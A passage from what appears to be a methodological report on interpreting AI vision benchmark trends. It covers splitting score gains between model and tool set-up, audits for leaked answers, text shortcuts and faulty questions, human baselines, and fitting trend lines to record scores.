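An evaluator can control for effort by running each model at several effort settings and plotting its score against the average number of tokens or the cost per question. If the new model scores higher at the same token count or cost, it is more efficient. If its curve only extends the old one to the right, most of the gain came from using more tokens or money.

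### Splitting a gain between model and set-up

When the model and the set-up both change, an evaluator can separate their effects by running both models in both set-ups. This is the smallest version of the factorial design that Zhang and colleagues recommend for harnesses.

Let S(m, s) be the score of model m in set-up s. The older model is m₀ and the newer one is m₁, and the old and new set-ups are s₀ and s₁. The total change is

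S(m₁, s₁) − S(m₀, s₀)

There are two ways to split it. If we change the model first and then the set-up, we get

[S(m₁, s₀) − S(m₀, s₀)] + [S(m₁, s₁) − S(m₁, s₀)]

where the left bracket is the model's contribution and the right bracket is the set-up's. If we change the set-up first, we get

[S(m₀, s₁) − S(m₀, s₀)] + [S(m₁, s₁) − S(m₀, s₁)]

where the left bracket is the set-up's contribution and the right bracket is the model's. Both sums equal the total, but they can give very different credit to the model. Here is an invented example:

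| | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 14% |
| Newer model | 20% | 44% |

Changing the model and adding Python together raise the score by 34 points, from 10% to 44%. If we change the model first, it contributes 10 points (29% of the gain) and Python contributes 24. If we add Python first, the model contributes 30 points (88%) and Python contributes 4.

The difference comes from the interaction, which is

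S(m₁, s₁) − S(m₁, s₀) − S(m₀, s₁) + S(m₀, s₀)

In the example it is 44 − 20 − 14 + 10, or 20 points. These points appear only when the newer model has Python, because the older one couldn't make good use of it. The result is clearest in three parts: 10 points from the model alone, 4 from Python alone and 20 from the combination. If a single split is necessary, averaging the two orders gives the model 20 points and Python 14. Economists call this average the Shapley value. It treats both causes equally but hides that most of the gain needed both.

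In Moonshot's table, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 17% on ZeroBench without Python and 34% with it, and Claude Fable 5 scored 23% and 46%. Going from Opus 4.8 without Python to Fable 5 with it adds 29 points. If we change the model first, the new model adds 6 points and Python adds 23. If we add Python first, Python adds 17 points and the new model adds 12. Python accounts for more of the gain in either order.

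The interaction here is 6 points, but it combines four scores, each with its own error. Its standard error is roughly 6 points, even allowing for all four runs using the same questions, so we can't conclude from these data that there is an interaction. Estimating an interaction reliably takes many more questions than estimating a simple gain.

Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. Python raised one model's score from 17% to 34% and the other's from 23% to 46%. The gains differ in points (17 and 23), but both scores doubled, and the change of model multiplies the score by about 1.35 with or without Python. Ratios stop working near the ceiling, since no model can double a score of 60%. Still, when starting scores are low, they are a reason not to read much into an interaction measured in points.

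### When some of the scores are missing

Developers often publish too few scores for this method. The worst example is BabyVision, a test of visual perception. K2.5 scored 36.5% in its technical report, presumably without tools, since the report labels ZeroBench scores with tools separately. K3's model card gives only a score with Python, 85.7%. These two scores don't show how much of the 49-point rise is due to Python.

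For CharXiv, scores are available for three of the four combinations of model and set-up. K2.5 scored 77.5% without Python, and K3 scored 84.8% without it and 91.3% with it. If we change the model first and then add Python, the model contributes 7.3 points and Python 6.5. We can't calculate the split in the other order without the missing score for K2.5 with Python. If Python had helped K2.5 as little on charts as tools did on ZeroBench, adding Python first would attribute nearly all of the 13.8-point gain to the model.

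Sometimes one of the four runs is impossible. Muse Spark 1.2 has no "max" setting, so nobody can measure its performance at that level of effort. An evaluator can still change the model first by running version 1.3 at "xhigh", which shows how much better the new model is at the old level of effort.

The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of changes. Testing two models in two set-ups takes four runs. If the tools, the reasoning effort and the grading all change along with the model, as they did between the ZeroBench team's results and Meta's, there are 16 combinations. Regrading stored answers cuts the number of runs to eight, and testing tools and effort one at a time cuts it further if the interactions between them are small.

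### Whether skill with tools belongs to the model

The right order for the split depends partly on whether skill with tools counts as part of a model's ability. There is a good argument that it does, since developers train models to use tools, and this training changes the weights just as training on images does. Meta trained Muse Spark 1.3 in many harnesses so that its skills would carry over to new ones. A model also needs some understanding of a photograph to decide which corner to enlarge. People who use AI for real work usually give it tools.

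On this view, the chart should show every model, old and new, with the same tools. In the invented example, the score would rise from 14% to 44%, and all 30 points would count as progress in the model. An older model that wrote faulty code or cropped the wrong area would score low because it was less capable.

The case against tools is that they can replace the ability the test is meant to measure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the weight of a protein by measuring positions in pixels, and in MUSE, separate OCR software did much of the reading for the word search. A score with Python can therefore rise even if the models themselves have not become better at seeing. If the chart is meant to track that ability, it should use runs without tools, and in the example it would rise from 10% to 20%.

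Providers shrink large images, so in runs without tools, part of any later gain may come from higher limits on image size instead of better perception. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing images that fit within every model's limit, or by cutting large ones into readable pieces before the test.

A possible compromise is to give the model a crop tool without general Python. The model can then look more closely but still has to do the counting and reading itself. The tool's value depends on the test, and cropping made little difference on a newer one, Humanity's Sixth Sense. If a model gains a lot from Python but nothing from cropping, the gain probably doesn't come from better resolution.

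On ZeroBench, the gap between scores with and without tools was close to zero for most models in the K2.5 comparison and 17 to 23 points for those in the K3 comparison. If later measurements that use one way of counting confirm that the gap grew, much of the progress in 2026 was in how well models use tools to examine an image.

Training a model together with its harness makes even this comparison harder. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta as saying that it trained Muse Spark 1.2 with its own coding harness, Muse Code, to get the best performance. The model may therefore do worse in a neutral harness, and an older model may do worse in Muse Code than in the harness of its time. Each of the four scores depends partly on how well the model and harness fit. Choosing tools for each model, as Meta does, reduces this problem but gives up the common set-up.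 Another option is to test every model in several harnesses, including a newly written one that no developer has trained on, and to report how much each model's score varies between them.

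## Audits for leaked answers, text shortcuts and faulty questions

Even if evaluators hold the set-up fixed, the questions themselves can make a score misleading. A model's training data may have included the answers, or the model may be able to work them out from the text without the image. Both raise its score without any improvement in vision. Wrong reference answers hold down the scores of models that have improved.

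### Leaked answers

Anyone can download ZeroBench's questions, images and answers as a single dataset. A developer that trains a model on a copy, deliberately or not, exposes it to all 100 answers. The ZeroBench site omits the answers to the examples it displays to reduce the risk of memorisation, but this helps only if the training data includes the site and not the dataset.

The most direct audit is to search the training data for material from the test. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (2026) compares benchmark images with 1.85 million figures from medical papers, and advises evaluators to inspect the overlapping images in the SLAKE benchmark or give them less weight. But many developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer leaks from the model's behaviour.

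One way is to alter the image so that the right answer changes. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, did this with MMStar, a multiple-choice test whose designers had tried to remove every question that models could answer without the image:

1. They picked a different option at random as the new right answer. For a question about a speed limit, for example, the answer might change from 35 to 45.
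2. GPT-4o wrote a detailed description of the image to fit the new answer.
3. An image generator redrew the picture from this description, guided by the outlines of the original.
4. People discarded altered pictures that didn't have one clear answer, which left 478 of the 1,500 questions.
5. Each model answered both versions, and Park and colleagues flagged it as contaminated if it did worse on the altered one.

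To check the method, they took two clean models and deliberately trained them on the test, for one to three passes and with two training methods each. Here are the clean models and two of the 12 contaminated ones:

| Model | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, after three passes | 54.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% |
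| Qwen2-VL-7B, after three passes | 99.0% | 56.0% |

All 12 contaminated models did worse on the altered images, by 7 to 43 points, and both clean models did better. The clean models' gains show that the altered questions are easier, which makes the method less sensitive. If a small leak raised Qwen's original score by 10 points and left its altered score unchanged, Qwen would still do better on the altered images and pass the test.

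Older tests were worse at detecting contamination in the same models. Rewording a question leaves the image unchanged, and a model may recognise the image. Rotating the answer options and requiring a right answer every time lowered the clean Qwen model's score by 6.1 points, almost as much as the 6.3 points lost by the version that had memorised 99% of the test. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) points out that when a test asks a model to fill in a hidden word, the image often contains that word, so the model can read it there and look contaminated when it isn't.

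An evaluator could run a simple version of the altered-image test on ZeroBench by using ordinary photo-editing software to change one price on the menu, and therefore the correct total. A model that still gave the old total would almost certainly have memorised it, while any other wrong answer would probably come from misreading a price.

#### Private twins and fresh questions

Evaluators can also keep a second set of similar questions private and look for models that do better on the public set. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, reports this comparison for 47 model configurations. Public and private results had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did notably better on the public questions. GIM was new, though, and its public questions probably had little time to leak, so the comparison will be more informative in a year or two.

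The public and private sets also need to be alike. For *MMBU*, a biomedical image test, D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues (2026) released 3,162 of their hardest questions with answers and kept 9,303 private. The private set includes images from sources with licensing restrictions, and the two sets differ in their mix of sources. They therefore warn against attributing the gap between the scores to difficulty alone. The same caution applies to treating the gap as evidence of leaked answers. Randomly splitting one pool of questions avoids this problem.

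Comparing a model's scores on ZeroBench and on a private set of 100 similar questions would detect leaked answers only if they raised the ZeroBench score by a lot. For a model that scores about 40%, chance alone can produce a gap of up to 14 points between two sets of 100 different questions.

Fresh questions offer similar protection for a while. In *MMBench-Live*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that collects recent images and writes questions to match an older test, MMBench. Each update takes one to two hours and costs about $30. In a manual check, 96% of the answers were correct. Six models kept roughly the same order on the new version, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but that is as much reshuffling as if every model had swapped places with a neighbour. A yearly record therefore can't continue from the old questions to the new ones unless some models answer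 both sets.

For ZeroBench, the scores are evidence against a large leak, at least up to July 2026. A model that had memorised the answers would score well without Python, but the best score without tools was 23%, and Python raised it a lot. By comparison, Qwen reached 99% after a few passes over its test. A leak of a few questions could still account for several of the 23 points.

### How MMMU-Pro removed text shortcuts

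A model can also answer some questions correctly from the text alone, without having seen the answers before. One question in MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, shows a cartoon about the Grange and asks which group supported the organization most strongly. The options include Western farmers and wealthy industrialists. A model can answer correctly from some knowledge of American history, without using the cartoon.

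Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, made a harder version of MMMU to reduce such shortcuts:

1. Four text-only models tried each question ten times without the image. Yue and colleagues dropped a question if at least three of the models got it right more than five times, then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 from each of 30 subjects.
2. Human experts, with help from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. They also removed 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, leaving 1,730.
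3. Annotators displayed each question on a screen and took a photo or screenshot of it, with varied fonts and backgrounds. In this version, the model gets only the picture and has to read the question from it.

The MMMU-Pro score is the average of the ten-option version and the photographed version. It was lower than the MMMU score for every model, by between 16.8 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 26.9 points (VILA-1.5-40B). Yue and colleagues also published the intermediate scores, which show where the points went:

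| Model | MMMU | After the text filter | With ten options | Photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9% | 46.8% | 35.9% | 14.1% |

The text filter lowered each of these models' scores by only four or five points. Adding options lowered them by about ten more, and much of that drop came from guesses being less likely to be right. If GPT-4o knew 53% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 64.7% with four options and about 59% with ten. So fewer lucky guesses explain a little over half of its 10.7-point fall, and more tempting wrong options probably explain the rest. VILA lost most of its points when it had to read the question from a photo. The full drop of 16.8 to 26.9 points therefore doesn't measure the share of MMMU that models had solved from the text.

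### Newer runs without the image

The text filter used models from 2024, and later ones know more. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks and tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. These are the results for MMMU-Pro, in a version with four options, where guessing gives about 25%:

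| Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% |

The model that scores highest without images scores lowest with them, so readers need both columns to judge which model uses images best.

Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image. Only 428 of the 1,730 questions were left, but scores with images fell by just eight or nine points for two of the models and not at all for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models can often guess from the text when they have no image, but they also get a lot from the image when they have it. Their scores without images therefore don't mean that over half of each model's normal score comes from the text.

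This filter also removes many sound questions. If three models each pick one of four options at random, only 42% of the questions will remain. Like other adversarial filtering, it also puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues themselves advise against treating the filtered scores as absolute or comparing them with those of other models.

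Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, show how to correct for chance matches between results with and without images. They ran three models on MMStar both ways, and the models' average accuracy was the same on 20.2% of the questions. When they shuffled the results without images among the questions 999 times, to break any link between the two runs, an average of 17.0% still matched. Only the remaining 3.2 points suggest a real problem with the benchmark, and these came mostly from mathematics and science questions. Every model got 164 of the 303 questions that originally matched wrong both times, which shows only that those questions were hard.

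The wording of the prompt also affects scores without images. GPT-5.1 did worse on most types of question when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they didn't mention the missing image. Without that warning, it often described an image that didn't exist and answered from the description. Other models decline to answer. In the MMStar audit, gpt-5-nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions asked without images. A yearly record of scores without images should use the same prompt every year and list refusals separately from wrong answers.

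Keeping questions private doesn't remove text shortcuts. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray test, with the images removed. The model beat all the leading multimodal models they tested on held-out questions, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It couldn't have memorised the answers to those questions, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written.

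ZeroBench has much less of this problem, because tasks such as adding up the prices on a menu require the image. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) audited 18 image benchmarks and removed questions that models could answer from the text, that nearly all models solved, or that had faults. It kept 96% of ZeroBench but only 15.7% of MMMU. Five small models averaged 51.2% on MMMU without images.

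A model can also improve on questions that do need the image by getting better at the reasoning that follows perception. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) separates perception from reasoning with 926 geometry problems, each with a diagram and a text description that contains the same facts. If a new model improves equally on both versions, the gain probably comes from better reasoning. The paper also tests perception directly with simple questions about the diagram, such as which angle has a marked size. ZeroBench's subquestions about single prices serve a similar purpose.

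### Faulty questions

Wrong reference answers can reverse a ranking when models are near the highest attainable score. Suppose eight of 100 reference answers are wrong, so a flawless model scores 92. A weaker model that answers 90 of the other 92 questions correctly and matches the wrong reference answer on three of the eight scores 93.

Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, corrected 106 of the 1,082 annotations in a long-document test. One reference answer gave a change of 60.3% when the correct answer was −60.3%. Another gave 17 as the number of entries in a table that has 15, because some entries ran over two lines. Weak models usually get such questions wrong anyway, so the errors mostly lower the scores of strong models. The resulting plateau looks the same as one caused by a limit on what the models can do.

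Zhang found the errors by checking one system's confident answers that had been marked wrong. This method is efficient, but it finds the errors that lowered that system's score, so correcting them may raise its score more than those of other systems. It also leaves the overall error rate unknown.

Questions that no model solves are also worth checking for faults. Yuan and colleagues found 695 of these among 23,250 questions, and human reviewers confirmed faults in 27.8% of them. A question is also suspicious if several models choose the same answer and the answer key marks it wrong. Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 such questions in MMStar, but they call them only candidates, and a person still has to check each one, because models often share mistakes. When two of their models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after shuffling.

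Letting a model decide which questions are faulty can remove valid ones. DatologyAI's *DatBench* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5.2 reviewed questions that 27 small models had all missed. The audit led to the removal of 24.3% of MMMU-Pro as mislabelled, ambiguous or unreadable. If all of these questions were faulty, a model could hardly score above 76% except by luck. GPT-5.6 Sol has scored 83% without tools, so some of the removed questions were probably valid but hard.

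Writing reference answers more carefully would prevent some of these errors. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper from Johns Hopkins, StepFun and Tsinghua, presents a new image-description test instead of auditing an old one. Three leading models describe each image, then rank and rewrite each other's descriptions. If they can't agree on one description, the image is dropped. People check the rest, and the agreed descriptions are the basis for 10,718 true-or-false criteria covering 1,038 images.

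This process should catch mistakes that only one model makes, but the human check has to catch mistakes that all three share. Dropping disputed images probably also removes some of the hardest ones. Each image has about four essential criteria, and a description that fails any of them scores zero. If 1% of these criteria were wrong, accurate descriptions would score zero on about 4% of the images.

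The ZeroBench team says that errors probably remain in its questions despite its checks, and it has asked the public to look for them, offering co-authorship to people who find new ones. Yuan and colleagues' audit removed only four of the 100 questions, for any reason, which suggests a ceiling of at least 96%. But their reviewers looked only at questions that a panel of models had judged faulty, and models aren't good at spotting wrong answers to questions they can't solve. A few errors matter little while scores are below 50%, but they will matter more as scores approach the ceiling.

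### Correcting questions without breaking the record

Suppose the ZeroBench team found five wrong reference answers and corrected them between two yearly tests. The older model had given the true answer to three of these questions, and the newer model gives it to all five. In this invented example, the scores would be:

| | Original answers | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 43% |
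| Newer model | 41% | 46% |

A chart that joined the two published scores would rise from 40% to 46%. When both models are scored against the corrected answers, the gain is only three points, so half of the apparent progress comes from the corrections. Scoring both against the original answers gives a gain of one point, which is too low because the errors hide some of the newer model's improvement.

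The team can get the 43% by regrading the older model's stored answers. If it deletes a question, it can leave that question out of both scores.

A reworded question is harder to deal with. Of Zhang's corrections, 38 changed the question. One question about a company's "total debt" didn't specify which kinds of debt to include, and the new wording names them. If an evaluator can no longer run an old model on the new wording, the fairest comparison uses only the unchanged questions. Zhang left 976 annotations unchanged, which is more than enough for this comparison.

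Version numbers show which scores can be compared. Zhang labels the corrected test v2.0, publishes the reason for nearly every change, and supplies the original file so that others can check the two against each other. Zhang warns that v2.0 scores aren't comparable with the old ones, partly because an LLM judge has replaced text matching. The corrected data file has the same name as the original so that existing software can read it, but this is risky because someone who copies only that file could easily lose track of the version.

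The record should include each model's full response from every attempt, along with the versions of the question and grader used. For ZeroBench's main questions, five attempts by each of 46 models come to about 23,000 responses, which is a small amount of text. Storing only "right" or "wrong" would make regrading impossible. Processed answers can also hide errors in the benchmark. An early version of Degtiarev and colleagues' software filled in some of the models' answers from the reference answers. After they fixed this, the number of questions where all the models disagreed with the reference answer rose elevenfold.

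## New tests and human baselines

Even with clean questions and an unchanged set-up, a higher score on one benchmark may reflect progress on only one kind of question. ZeroBench, for instance, depends heavily on counting and reading small details. Evaluators can check for a more general gain in visual ability by giving the same models other tests. The most useful are those that didn't exist when developers trained the models, because nobody could have prepared for them.

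### MMMU-Pro from launch to retirement

When Yue and colleagues released MMMU-Pro in September 2024, GPT-4o had the best official score, 51.9%, averaged across the ten-option and photographed versions.

Vals AI, a company that tests models from many developers, kept an independent record. It used the easier four-option version, with one attempt per question:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
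| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 64.0% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 77.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 88.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | by September 2026 | 90.6% |

The score rose by 13 points in the first four months of this series and only three in the last ten. In the final table, from September 1, 2026, the 11 models ranked behind Fable 5.1 are within 1.9 points of each other, and Vals AI puts the standard error at about one point. This fits the definition of saturation. Vals AI has archived the table and no longer runs the test on new models.

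Models have more room to improve on the official version. Moonshot AI, which says it followed the official protocol, reports 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol without tools, compared with 88.8% in Vals AI's table. Artificial Analysis still adds new models to its *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, and gives both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon 89%. Those scores can't simply extend Vals AI's series, because the two companies may use different set-ups.

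An archived table also keeps any errors it contained. Vals AI lists Qwen 3.5 Plus at 22.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and the cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash at 81.9%. Qwen 3.5 Plus used about 7,500 tokens per question on average, close to Vals AI's default limit of 8,192, so the limit probably cut off many of its answers.

### BabyVision

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests visual skills that children develop early. One of the 388 questions shows 49 tigers and asks which one is different. Others ask the model to follow a tangled line to its end, or to count the blocks in a stack when some are hidden.

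The researchers took the 22 question types from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development. They picked about 100 example images, then searched the web for similar ones and found about 4,000 candidates. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each suitable image. Two experts checked each question independently, and it stayed only if they agreed on the answer. The paper doesn't describe filtering out questions that models could solve.

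In January 2026, with a plain prompt, the best models were far below the adult average of 94.1%, and much further apart than on MMMU-Pro:

| Model | MMMU-Pro, four options | BabyVision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.7% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.0% | 14.2% |

Six months later, models had almost closed the gap with adults, at least when they could use Python. In Moonshot AI's July 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.2%, GPT-5.5 83.6%, Kimi K3 85.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Claude Fable 5 90.5%. LLM Stats' *BabyVision* lists an intermediate model, Kimi K2.6, at 68.5%, but it is unclear whether K2.6 used Python.

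Python may account for much of this rise, because code can do some of these tasks even if the model sees poorly. It can compare the tigers pixel by pixel, or search a maze for an open path. Chen and colleagues blame the low scores on a "verbalization bottleneck", in which models turn an image into something like words before they reason about it, and words can't capture the exact curve of a line. They suggest that progress may require new model designs. Python can avoid this bottleneck by measuring the curve directly.

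Training on similar questions may have helped too. Chen and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 such questions, and its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its score for pattern completion rose by 22 points, but its score for following lines and paths fell slightly, from 10.8% to 9.6%. A large developer can train on far more examples, though the experiment doesn't show how much that would raise scores.

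### Humanity's Sixth Sense

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests what people infer from a scene at a glance, using 522 tasks, of which 288 have an image and 234 have a video. One task is to judge whether a car would fit between two parked cars. Another is to judge whether the letter T on a Wal-Mart sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6 Astra wrongly answered yes because the T is above the stop sign in the picture, but the stop sign is not directly below the T in the actual scene.

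GPT-6 Astra had the best score of any model in the paper, 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%. Scale Labs has since added Gemini 4 Argon to its leaderboard at 55.4%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about four points, so it isn't clear which model is better.

The models need the images and videos. Without them, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%, and most of that came from lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. The grading also seems sound. Guo and colleagues had judges from three companies grade the same five models, and all the judges ranked them in the same order. Their scores for any one model differed by at most 3.6 points.

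#### Why the models fail

Claude Opus 5 sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause. It attributed 53% to perception, such as misjudging which way someone is facing, and 41% to missing or misreading something the scene only implies, such as a motive. It classified only 5% as reasoning errors. These shares are rough because Opus 5 had the question, the reference answer and the failed answer, but not the image. If an answer gave the wrong direction for a person, for example, Opus 5 had no way to determine whether the model had misread the picture or guessed.

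An experiment with tools gives more direct evidence. Guo and colleagues ran four models on 388 of the tasks in coding harnesses, where the models could enlarge images and extract video frames. With these tools, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, but GPT-6 Astra's rose only from 54.4% to 59.3%. Across the four models, failures from missing the decisive clue fell from 154 to 110, while failures from mistaking overlap in the picture for alignment in depth fell only from 102 to 101.

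For example, one task asks where a hanging light bulb would land if it fell near a bald man. Without tools, Opus 5 correctly answered in all three attempts that the bulb would land behind him. With tools, it could enlarge the picture, but this didn't add the missing depth. It drew a vertical line through the bulb, measured the position of the man's head to the pixel, and wrongly concluded that the bulb would hit him.

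Raising reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest added about 11 points for GPT-6 Astra, six for Claude Opus 5.5 and three for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### How human baselines are made

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same test. It depends on who takes the test and under what conditions:

| Test | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, ten options | Experts (estimated) | 73.0–85.4% |
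| BabyVision, all 388 questions | 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree | 94.1% |
| BabyVision, 20 questions | 20 children in each age group | about 40% at age 3, 65% at 6, 88% at 12 |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 20 annotators | 93.1% |

The children's scores come from The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* and are approximate readings of a chart. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 45% on the same 20 questions, between the scores of the three-year-olds and the six-year-olds. That is only nine correct answers, with a Wilson interval of 26% to 66%. The children all came from one school population.

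#### Average people and the best people

The date when models reach "human-level" performance can shift by several months depending on whether the baseline is an average person or the best person. On the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, the estimated scores are 75.4% for the weakest experts, 82.1% for middle experts and 88.6% for the best. In Vals AI's table, o1 passed the lowest of these scores in December 2024, models from November 2025 passed the middle one, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 passed the highest by July 2026. On the official version, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 83.0% without tools, still below the best experts' 85.4%.

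These estimates are based on experts' answers to the original test, described in *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), and no expert took MMMU-Pro for them. *MMMU-Pro* keeps an answer if the expert had written out a solution. Otherwise, it replaces the answer with a random choice from the longer list of options and recalculates the score. It also assumes that experts would do equally well on the photographed version. That seems reasonable for people, but it could have been checked by testing a few.

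#### Time and access to the image

People usually score higher with more time, especially on tasks such as mazes and block counts, where they can check their work. The children had 45 minutes for 20 questions, or just over two minutes per question. A three-year-old's score probably depends on attention and patience as well as vision.

If people can enlarge an image on their screen, the fairest comparison is with a model that can do the same. Video raises a similar problem. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, GPT and Claude models received at most 500 still frames per clip, so they saw the longest clip, 28 minutes, at one frame every 3.4 seconds, while a person watching it sees continuous motion. GPT-6 Astra gained 18 points on video tasks when its limit rose from 10 frames to 500. But the frame limit can't explain most of the gap to people, because GPT-6 Astra trails them by almost as much on still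 images (39 points) as on video (41 points).

#### Questions that people agree on

The rules for choosing questions can raise the human score, just as adversarial filtering lowers model scores. Suppose half the candidate questions are clear, with a 95% chance that any one person gives the intended answer, and half are murky, with a 60% chance. People would average 77.5% on the full set. If a question is kept only when three reviewers all give the intended answer, 86% of clear questions and 22% of murky ones remain, and people average 88% on this smaller set.

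BabyVision and Humanity's Sixth Sense both chose questions in roughly this way. Guo and colleagues kept only 522 of 3,466 tasks, and all three reviewers had to approve each one. Some rule like this is necessary because a question can't have a reference answer unless people agree on one. But it means the 93.1% measures how well people do on questions that people find clear, and they would do worse on a random sample of questions about everyday scenes.

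### What the low first scores mean

The best models scored about 50% on both new tests at launch. One explanation is that models lack visual abilities that older tests don't measure. Another is that test makers choose tasks that current models fail.

Neither paper describes removing questions because a particular model answered them correctly, and Guo and colleagues say that people alone wrote and reviewed their tasks. The low scores therefore can't come from this kind of filtering, which made ZeroBench's starting score zero. The question writers may still have had known weaknesses of models in mind.

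A test's choice of subject is harder to rule out as an influence. Researchers tend to build tests where they have noticed models doing badly, and a test that models already pass gets little attention. Humanity's Sixth Sense also excludes specialist knowledge and calculation, two of the things models do best. Its scores are evidence about one difficult part of vision, not about visual ability as a whole.

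BabyVision's results are fairly strong evidence that the gap between models and adults in January was broad. Its subjects came from material for children, which nobody designed to defeat AI, and the best model scored below the adult average on all 22 question types. The smallest gap was about 17 points, on a task about observing lines. If the models had only a few weak spots, they should have matched adults on some question types.

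Better vision, training on similar puzzles and access to Python could each have produced the quick rise on BabyVision, so the rise doesn't prove that the gap between models and people was an artefact. But it shows that a large gap can be a poor guide to how long it will last.

### The same models on old and new tests

Sixteen models appear in both Vals AI's MMMU-Pro table and the results for Humanity's Sixth Sense. Here are seven of them:

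| Model | MMMU-Pro, four options | Humanity's Sixth Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.6% | 40.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.9% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.1% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.2% | 25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.6% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.0% | 21.6% |

Across all 16 models, the rank correlation is 0.79, so models that do better on MMMU-Pro usually do better on the new test. This suggests that progress on MMMU-Pro did not come only from learning its style of question. However, the shared ability may not be visual, since a model that reasons better or follows instructions more carefully could improve on both tests. Comparing the models on a text-only test as well would help separate visual ability from these more general skills.

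Humanity's Sixth Sense also separates models that now score about the same on MMMU-Pro. Of the 16 models, the top ten on MMMU-Pro are within 2.6 points of each other on that test, but their scores on the new one range from 25.5% to 41.6%.

The best evidence of a general gain comes from comparing older and newer models from the same developer on Humanity's Sixth Sense:

| Older model | Newer model | Gain |
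|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8: 23.5% | Claude Opus 5.5: 44.6% | 21.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: 30.0% | GPT-6.1 Sol: 46.6% | 16.6 points |
| Muse Spark 1.2: 24.5% | Muse Spark 1.3: 37.4% | 12.9 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash: 32.6% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 41.6% | 9.0 points |
| Claude Fable 5: 34.5% | Claude Fable 5.1: 40.8% | 6.3 points |

All of these models came out before the paper, so their developers are unlikely to have trained them on its questions. Guo and colleagues ran them all without tools and graded them the same way, and no filter put the older models at a disadvantage. Muse Spark 1.3 again ran at a higher effort setting than version 1.2, which may explain part of its gain. Extra effort can't explain the largest gain, because Opus 5.5 ran at a lower setting than Opus 4.8.

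These gains all come from recent models, so they don't show whether the rise in ZeroBench scores during its first year was equally general. Running GPT-4o and other models from early 2025 on Humanity's Sixth Sense would extend the comparison back to ZeroBench's launch. Testing future models will be less informative, because the questions are now public and developers may train on them.

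## Curves fitted to the scores, and forecasts from them

A curve fitted to a series of scores gives a rate of progress and a forecast. Both depend on which scores the analyst includes and what shape of curve they choose.

### From scores to a trend line

Making a trend line usually takes three steps:

1. Date each score by the model's release, not by the day of the test. An evaluator may run a 2025 model in late 2026, but its score is still evidence about 2025.
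2. Keep only the record-setting models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier release.
3. Fit a line by least squares, which makes the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible in total.

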